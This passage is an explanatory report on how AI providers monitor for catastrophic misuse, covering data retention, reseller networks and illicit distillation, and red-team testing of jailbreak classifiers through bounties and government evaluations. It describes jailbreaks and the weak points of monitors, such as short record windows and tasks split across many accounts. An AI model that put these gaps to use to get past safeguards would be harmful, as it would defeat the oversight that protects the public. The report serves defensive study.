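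False alarms make this worse, because on a large service they can far outnumber the real ones. Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged requests and replies for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. If a flag from the first screen were enough for Anthropic to keep an exchange, nearly all the exchanges kept would belong to innocent people, many of them scientists and security workers with sensitive projects. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, including logs, metadata and safety signals. A customer considering EFS should ask how the two-year rule applies to it.

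Technical guarantees could replace some of the promises. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, proposes running safety checks with confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation then lets the customer verify which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Detectors need frequent updates, and each new version could reveal more than the last unless somebody checks it.

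One argument for the provider keeping its own records is expertise. A bank's security team can recognise a stolen password, but it probably has no virologist to judge whether a series of biology questions is dangerous. The provider may have such specialists, and it sees attempts against many customers. Under EFS, Anthropic also loses material to learn from, because it does not train its classifiers on the stored exchanges. If an attacker uses a new method in one customer's account, other customers may not benefit from its discovery unless that customer shares what it found.

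The compromise still looks like the best option for an established bank or hospital, which would otherwise insist on no storage or go to a competitor. A monitor whose alerts the customer reviews itself finds more misuse than no monitor. The argument is much weaker for a small, unfamiliar company that resells access to people the provider has never vetted. With such a company, the provider needs to be able to read flagged exchanges itself. Neither announcement gives a recall or false positive rate for the private systems, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the extra privacy reduces detection.

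### Is 30 days the right period?

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published evidence that 30 days is the right retention period. Anthropic's September announcement says only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". The number may be based more on custom than on measurement, since OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days.

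How long providers should keep records depends on how long an attack lasts. One day of records would cover the three-hour cloud takeover described earlier, and 30 days would cover the three weeks of attacks with a stolen access key. But 30 days may not be enough for biological work, which OpenAI thought could take months.

Suppose someone makes ten revealing requests, one every ten days. A 30-day record would contain about three of them at a time, and a 90-day record about nine. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the record contains five such requests would never do so with the 30-day record, however well it recognised them.

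Instead of keeping everything for longer, a monitor can keep a short note of what each user has obtained and delete the conversation, as Magnet's inventory of components does. These notes take little space and reveal less than full transcripts, but a reviewer who later doubts an alarm cannot check them against the original words. Customers who store their own records could also keep them for longer without giving the provider any more access. The Stack reported that EFS would let customers apply their own retention policies. However, a customer hiding misuse would prefer a short retention period.

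## Recognising many accounts run by one operator

Providers file their records by account, and most of the monitors described so far treat each account as one person. This assumption fails when one operator holds many accounts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Iranian user who built malware to spy on people inside Iran worked through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator. A group in Russia developing software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a monitor that checked each account separately would have found nothing wrong with those eight.

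The assumption also fails when one account serves many people. A reseller network passes requests from many hidden customers to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there who want it often go through such a network, and many of them may only want help with programming. The operators open accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and replace each account the provider bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

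Many legitimate products send their users' questions to Claude through a single company account, so passing on other people's requests is not suspicious in itself. But a legitimate company tells the provider who it is and can answer for its users.

### Stolen access

Resellers use some real customers' accounts without their knowledge. A company's software gets access to a model by sending an API key, which works much like a password. Companies sometimes leave these keys in public code, mobile apps or websites by mistake. Criminals collect the keys and sell them through brokers to resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out. The thief uses the model for free, and the provider attributes all of this use to the key's owner.

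A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys, so its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. To notice this, a provider has to distinguish two users of one account, and the best evidence is activity that departs from the owner's usual habits. Cancelling the stolen key is better than banning the account because it stops the thief without punishing the owner, who only has to replace the key.

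Resellers can also defraud their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

Shared accounts also cause false positives in monitors that combine evidence over time. Suppose a dozen strangers use one reseller account. One asks for a login form, another for an email template and a third for help with web hosting. A monitor that keeps an inventory of requests for each account would flag this one for assembling a phishing kit, although none of its users was doing so.

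### The smallpox-family grant application

The grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, came from one of more than a dozen customers who shared a single reseller account. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and connected through US servers that concealed the user's location.

This customer wanted funding to study live viruses in a state-linked laboratory, and wrote that secure facilities for dangerous pathogens were available. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if something went wrong. Anthropic points out that knowing how to weaken such a virus would also help someone preserve or strengthen its defences against the immune system.

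The application would have looked much the same if an established laboratory had written it through its own account. The evidence of concealment was that the operator logged in through the same proxies (servers that relay traffic and hide its origin) as the accounts Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic does not say whether the proxies led it to the account or only confirmed an earlier suspicion.

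The whole application took about an hour, so a monitor that follows a user over weeks would have had little activity to analyse. The customer could also return through another of the relay's accounts, whose history would not show the earlier work. Knowing that two accounts belong to the same relay helps only partly, because it does not reveal which customer sent which request.

### Why distillation matters for misuse

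The best-documented coordinated abuse of AI services is illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student", and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without the consent of the teacher's developer.

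Illicit distillation, such as copying Claude's coding ability to build a competing product, injures nobody and so is not catastrophic misuse. It matters here partly because the companies that Anthropic accuses of it use the same kind of reseller network as people with more dangerous aims. Their campaigns are also large enough that providers have studied these networks closely.

The copied model, trained on Claude's replies, may also be dangerous when others run it, because it lacks Claude's classifiers and account monitoring, which run on Anthropic's servers. Its developer can add new safeguards, but nobody can monitor how people use the model once it is released for download.

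Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning ability helps with almost any task. But Anthropic's report gives no figures, and the company has a commercial interest in presenting the copying of its models as a security threat.

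### From 860 requests a day to six

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, it attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China.

The largest was by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which are especially useful for training another model.

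According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers did not know they were using Claude. One of them, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. To find who wrote that request, an investigator starting from the account would have had to trace it first to Moonshot and then to Moonshot's customer.

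The average number of exchanges per account per day shows how differently these networks spread their traffic. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for Zhipu and Xiaomi, and an earlier count for Alibaba. The earlier count comes from a letter to US senators, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
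|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

These are rough averages. The Zhipu figure assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, and some accounts in every network were probably much busier than others. Still, the highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. Six requests a day is light use for one person, and a business whose software calls the model automatically could easily send 860. A limit strict enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would therefore flag many ordinary customers.

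Volume per account is not a stable sign of a single operator. Alibaba's average per account was about 26 a day in the spring and about 860 at the later peak, although the two counts may cover different sets of accounts. OpenAI saw even less traffic per account in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, an average of four per account.

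### What links the accounts

Providers therefore look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek behaved identically, shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, as if someone were dividing one large job among them. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as a group because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes. Anthropic relied on their request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request), which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

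The content of requests can also reveal a network. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might write such a prompt, but an innocent explanation becomes unlikely when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all target the same narrow ability. Changes in traffic over time are also informative. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

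A single shared feature is weak evidence that accounts belong to one operator. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, one operator controls 5,000 of them, and a feature appears on 90% of the operator's accounts but only 1% of everyone else's. Flagging every account with that feature would catch 4,500 of the operator's accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones.

Now suppose the provider requires three such signs, and that they occur independently:

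operator's accounts with all three = 5,000 × 0.9³ ≈ 3,645

innocent accounts with all three ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.01³ = 10

The signs that link accounts to one operator are often not independent. Employees of one company may share a payment card, an office network and a working day, so an account that shows one of these signs is likely to show the others. If the signs were independent, almost every flagged account would belong to the operator. But if just one ordinary account in a thousand belonged to such a group, the same rule would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, and only about 27% of the flagged accounts would be the operator's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider needs signs that do not all have the same innocent cause, such as a link to an account it has already banned.

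Research on fake reviews faces a similar problem and has had some success. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, propose a method that begins without looking at accounts at all. It compares a product's ratings in each period with that product's usual ratings, and gives the period a score, *d*, which is positive if the ratings are more unusual than chance would explain. Only then does it look at who took part, and add up the scores for each account:

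account score = sum of (number of ratings the account gave in a period × that period's *d*)

An account accumulates a high score if it repeatedly reviews products when their ratings are distorted. Reviewing often when ratings are normal adds little to the score, because the positive and negative scores tend to cancel out.

The researchers tested this by adding artificial manipulation to historical Amazon reviews. They kept the manipulated reviews the same and changed only how often each fake account appeared. The AUC rose from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to about 0.8 as the accounts were reused more often. The method does not cover campaigns that use disposable accounts or accounts that nobody can link from one occasion to the next.

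Reuse also matters on AI services. New accounts take effort and money to set up, so operators have a reason to reuse cards, servers and software even when they discard the accounts. The orthopoxvirus relay's proxies are an example of this reuse.

The method starts from a measurable distortion, and this step carries over less well. Fake reviewers have to change a product's ratings to achieve anything, and the site can measure that change. Mass distillation leaves a comparable trace in the provider's overall traffic because it concentrates huge numbers of requests on a few abilities. But if someone needs only a hundred answers for a weapon, their requests would make no visible difference to a service that handles millions a day, and the provider would have no distortion to start from.

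### Who is behind a network?

Recognising that accounts belong together is easier than proving which company directs them. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. OpenAI had made a similar accusation in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google also said it had been a victim, citing an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported.

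On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency backed the providers' claims, jointly accusing six Chinese companies of systematic extraction since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies may have their own evidence, but the records of who used a model come from the providers making the accusations.

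Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. Even if distillation is common, that does not rebut the specific charge that the companies used false identities and stolen cards. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported on Anthropic's letter in June. The expert they quoted, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

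When US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3, several independent researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic has since published much more detail, but outsiders still cannot inspect the underlying records.

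For detecting catastrophic misuse, whether the networks exist matters more than who gave the orders, which is disputed. Three competing providers have reported extraction attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe campaigns spread over thousands of accounts. Even if Anthropic named the wrong company in some cases, the networks would be just as available to someone planning an attack.

### Banning a whole network

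Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts associated with resellers. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. Individual bans would warn the operator while leaving most of the network in place, and the operator could learn from each ban which habits to change.

However, waiting allows more harm, and how much depends on the kind of misuse. Another day of distillation gives a competitor more training data, up to 3 million exchanges in Alibaba's case, but this harm builds gradually, whereas an attacker could take over a company's systems in that time. So a provider that is still mapping a network would have to block dangerous exchanges immediately, even if this alerts the operator.

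Anthropic also has classifiers that detect distillation attempts, which try to extract a model's abilities. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. To make replies less useful for copying, it shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Distillation classifiers would not flag a biological question sent through the same accounts, but banning the network would cut off everyone who used it.

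Banning accounts may cut an operator off only briefly. Alibaba's operators had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the network did not belong to one company, and an investigation that followed only Alibaba's requests could have missed part of it.

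The early bans seem to have achieved little, judging by Anthropic's counts. Its 10 June letter to the senators reported 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, while its September report gave a figure of more than 151 million from May to July. If both figures measure the same campaign, over 120 million exchanges either took place after Anthropic had identified it or were missed in the first count.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the intrusion, but accounts that raise no suspicion go unchecked.

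As with trusted access, the person who passes the check may not be the one who writes the requests. A reseller can pay people to verify accounts, and the real owner of a stolen key would pass the check. Some criminals also steal verified identities. One group that Anthropic investigated lured victims to imitation websites, let them complete a genuine identity check for another online service, and then took over the verified session.

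Providers can also wrongly suspect honest users. A traveller, or an employee whose company routes its traffic through another country, can look like someone evading a regional restriction. Some honest users will not want to hand over a passport to keep using a chatbot. Anthropic does not report how many accounts it has asked to verify, how many failed, or how many of those that failed belonged to resellers.

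## Testing the detectors by red-teaming

To estimate how much misuse their detectors miss, providers recruit people to attack the safeguards and count how often they get through.

### Turning a feared harm into a test

The organisers of a red-team test first choose a harm and a type of attacker. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check each exchange against written rules, concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers then decide what to give the testers, such as time, free access and feedback. In a public challenge in February 2025, for example, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker could find that out only by trying to follow the instructions.

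The organisers also have to control the false positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything is impossible to jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of the requests in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, before comparing how well the systems resisted attack.

The next step is to prepare target questions that the safeguards should block and a guide for grading the answers. Cunningham and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each of eight questions, and used its answers to list the key information a good reply would contain. Another model then checked the testers' results against the list.

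Finally, the organisers need a pass mark. In the paper, a question counts as answered if the reply meets at least half as many criteria as the undefended model's reply did. If the undefended model met 16 of 20 criteria, a reply must meet at least eight to pass. The paper calls an attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight questions a "high-risk vulnerability", but its main claim is about attacks that get answers to all eight.

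After each round, engineers fix the weaknesses the testers found, and the testing starts again. In the later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading guides, to practise on. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for each reply that was at least 75% as detailed as the undefended model's. They also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions.

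### No universal jailbreak, and then one

In its first test of this kind, Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. Anthropic revised it to reduce both problems, then opened the week-long public challenge, which had eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it.

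Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's challenge. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last question. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had completed it.

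Money may also have made a difference. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day and eventually paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each estimated hour of participants' effort. Most participants earned nothing, so this was a cheap way to get thousands of hours of testing, but a professional with a valuable jailbreak may be able to sell it for more elsewhere.

The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. Even this small error rate could matter when one or two successes decide a contest, so the company regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

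Cunningham and colleagues then tested four designs. The screens improved considerably, but the comparison is based on only a few breaks.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
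| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, which Anthropic calls production-grade. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is the lowest in the table, but at the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only 1.7 on average. Testers would then find one or none almost half the time by chance. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The results suggest that the newest design is at least as robust as the cascade, but they do not show that it is harder to break.

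The zero for the cascade needs correcting. In a conference abstract, Cunningham and colleagues reported that no attack on this system had answered all eight questions. In a footnote to their full paper, they add that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So bounty hunters missed weaknesses in the cascade despite making more than half a million attempts. The same could be true of the newest system, for which the paper reports no universal jailbreaks.

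### How much depends on the pass mark

The requirement to answer every question makes "no universal jailbreak" easier to achieve than it sounds. Take an attack that has an independent 90% chance of working on each question. The chance that it answers all eight on a single run is:

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

The attack has a 96% chance of answering at least six questions, so it would almost always count as a high-risk vulnerability, but it would usually fail Anthropic's strictest test. Its chance of complete success would be 35% with the ten questions of the prototype test and 59% with five. Testers can retry and improve an attack, so these figures are only a guide to how the number of questions changes the difficulty.

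The one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system must have got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, since no attack got answers to all eight. Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, so this attack might count as universal.

The required level of detail matters just as much. If an attack's weakest answer has 45% of the undefended model's detail, the attack fails at a pass mark of 50% and succeeds at 45%, even though the attacker gets the same text either way.

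The right pass mark depends on the attacker. A novice who needs help with every step of making a weapon would gain little from a jailbreak that works on some steps and gives half the detail on others, so the all-eight rule is reasonable for that threat. An expert who is stuck on one step might need only one good answer, so for experts the number of individual questions answered would be a better measure than the number of universal jailbreaks.

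None of these marks measures danger directly, because an answer can be detailed but wrong, or short and still contain the information someone was missing.

### What bounties, specialists and automated attacks find

Public bounties attract people with varied backgrounds and habits, so they are good at finding approaches that the company's own staff did not think of. They also give a rough idea of how much effort a successful attack takes. However, the organisers don't know how skilled the participants are or how hard they tried. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers free access to the model and counted only those who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who used it for other purposes.

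OpenAI runs its biology bounties as private programmes with vetted applicants. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but reduced the challenge to five questions, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

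In both rounds, the tester had to start from a new chat and avoid triggering moderation. An attempt that got answers but triggered moderation would fail, so the rounds tested detection as well as refusal.

OpenAI made the bounty permanent in July 2026. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and put GPT-5.6 and later frontier models in scope. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps effective jailbreaks away from attackers but makes the results harder to use as public evidence. OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether anyone won the earlier rounds, so it may have raised the reward because the old one attracted too little effort, or because it now considers a jailbreak more serious.

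Specialist teams can spend longer on one system and build their own tools, as the experts who broke Anthropic's cascade did. Anthropic has also used outside groups such as FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Human testers can also find faults unrelated to the classifier's judgement. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier offers no protection if a configuration error stops it from running, so they recommend testing the whole service end to end.

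Automated attacks, such as Anthropic's 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, are useful because engineers can repeat them after every change. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that engineers who rely on such tests alone may fit the classifier to them. Other automated methods search for new weaknesses. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, announced a method that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

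Running ordinary capability tests with the safeguards on can also help show whether the detectors work. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the older Opus 4.8 because its classifiers recognised the tasks and passed them to the older model. This confirms that the classifiers detect open requests for cyber work, but it provides little evidence about whether they detect disguised ones.

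### How long the British government's experts need

AISI tests the safeguards of several leading companies, so it can make comparisons that no single provider can. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks reliably got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, a stricter standard than getting answers with half the detail.

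The time needed to jailbreak a system had increased, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This improvement did not extend to every system or subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Companies have put more work into defending against biological misuse, and a subject with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend.

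In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. Providers can therefore make their models more robust if they choose to spend the money, but they can also release a very capable model with weak defences.

AISI then tested the launch version of Fable 5. Within a few hours, AISI's experts had a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. After about two days, they had extended it to multi-step harmful actions with the model working as an agent. They did not get the model to complete a long malicious task from start to finish.

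AISI advised against comparing "a few hours" with the seven hours from 2025 and concluding that progress has stopped. Its reasons were that the results were interim, the testing period was short, and its staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. The seven hours were also for a different subject, biology.

Hours of expert effort also measure only how hard it is to discover a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, a person with little skill may be able to copy it in minutes. A system that takes seven hours to break is well protected against that person only if the method stays secret or the provider fixes the weakness quickly.

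### Did anyone break Fable 5?

Fable 5's restriction on cyber attacks "was bypassed within days", according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true, because bypassing one restriction does not require a universal jailbreak.

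Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they allow a user to do. Its classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak lets through only those. A narrow harmful jailbreak allows one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, including the Amazon researchers' bypass.

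AISI's result is harder to classify under this scheme. Its jailbreak worked on requests about both discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and later on agent actions, so it seems broader than one narrow behaviour. Whether it unlocked a whole class depends on how broadly Anthropic defines the class.

Some claims of a jailbreak also turn out to be mistaken. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Such confusion may arise because Fable 5's safeguards pass blocked requests to a weaker model, whose answer can look like the result of a successful attack even though the safeguard worked. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders could not check its records.

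To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale replaces a single pass mark with scores on four questions.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
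| Ease of use in an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no quick fix is possible, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

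Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass, which gave little uplift over weaker models, would score very low.

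The scale is fairer than a pass-fail test that treats every jailbreak alike. But it measures how much one model adds to what attackers already have, so a jailbreak can become less "severe" just because competitors have released models that give the same help. The scale helps providers decide which jailbreak to fix first. A government that wants to know how much danger the public faces would need to look at all the models together.

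The wording of later claims has changed along with the standard. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because of its greater cyber ability, so its safeguards were still more likely to block harmless requests than Opus 5's.

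### How a break becomes a repair

Finding a weakness helps only if the provider then changes the detector. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, in which the provider expects some jailbreaks to succeed and retrains the defence using a few observed examples. This approach suits classifiers like Anthropic's, which learn from machine-written examples.

By 30 June 2026, 18 days after the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had retrained the classifier to block the Amazon bypass in more than 99% of cases. The company said that when the bypass still worked, the reply might lack the detail an attacker would need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that they were extremely strong.

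Less than three weeks is fast for retraining and outside testing, but the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. A new method, or a sufficiently different version of the old one, needs its own test. This repair also added false alarms. If every repair does, the model could gradually become useless for security work, so engineers have to rerun the tests with harmless requests as well as attacks.

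Old attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check that a new version still has the previous version's protections. For these tests to work, engineers have to keep some attacks out of the training data, because a classifier can learn to recognise particular examples without learning what makes them harmful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on earlier attacks, they used only attacks by testers whose exchanges had never been used in training.

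Providers can also use red-team results to adjust how sensitive a detector is. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the cascade's first classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

Providers have to repeat this red-teaming often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the third version of Fable in five months. Each new model needs newly trained probes, so a successful attack or a fix on the old version is weak evidence about the new one until someone reruns the tests.

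Providers also need a way to receive new findings. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying a preliminary defence against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them independently.

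### One conversation or a whole campaign

The bounties described above all test whether a jailbreak can get answers past the screen. A provider also needs to know whether it would notice an operator who works towards a weapon for weeks, perhaps through many accounts. A jailbreak bounty can make the provider's ability to detect such an operator look better or worse than it is.

Red-teaming can make the defence look weaker than it is, because testers can fail as often as they like. In the test of Anthropic's newest system, they made about 114 attempts an hour on average. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace. A provider should easily spot a customer who sent thousands of requests about weapons and had many of them blocked. Anthropic made this point about its public challenge, in which it left the classifiers unchanged. In normal service,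 it said, it could have investigated people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updated the defences during the attack.

But a bounty can also make the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker doesn't need one jailbreak that works for every question, and could use different methods for different parts of a task. Testers have less incentive to look for such combinations under the reward rules. OpenAI's 2025 programme paid less than half as much for a set of prompts as for a single prompt, and Anthropic reduced its payments for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attacker who buys a finished jailbreak also avoids the thousands of failed attempts that would have exposed them.

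A test of campaign detection has to measure how much of the work the operator had done before being caught, how many of the operator's accounts the provider found, and how long the staff took to act on the alarm. If the test recorded only whether the operator was caught, a monitor that caught the operator after a tenth of the work would get the same score as one that did so after nine-tenths, although the second would have let nearly all the help through.

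Published simulations cover parts of this, such as tests of Magnet, tests of the monitor that groups requests from different accounts, and tests of how visible a divided task is. These studies are better evidence about campaigns than any jailbreak bounty. But they use artificial background traffic and test a monitor without the identity checks, payment records and human investigators that a real provider would also have.

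A live exercise could include all of these. The provider would give a trusted team a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, let it open accounts as a real operator would, and keep the plan secret from the investigators. The exercise would take staff away from real cases for weeks, and each campaign would yield only one result, however many requests it involved.

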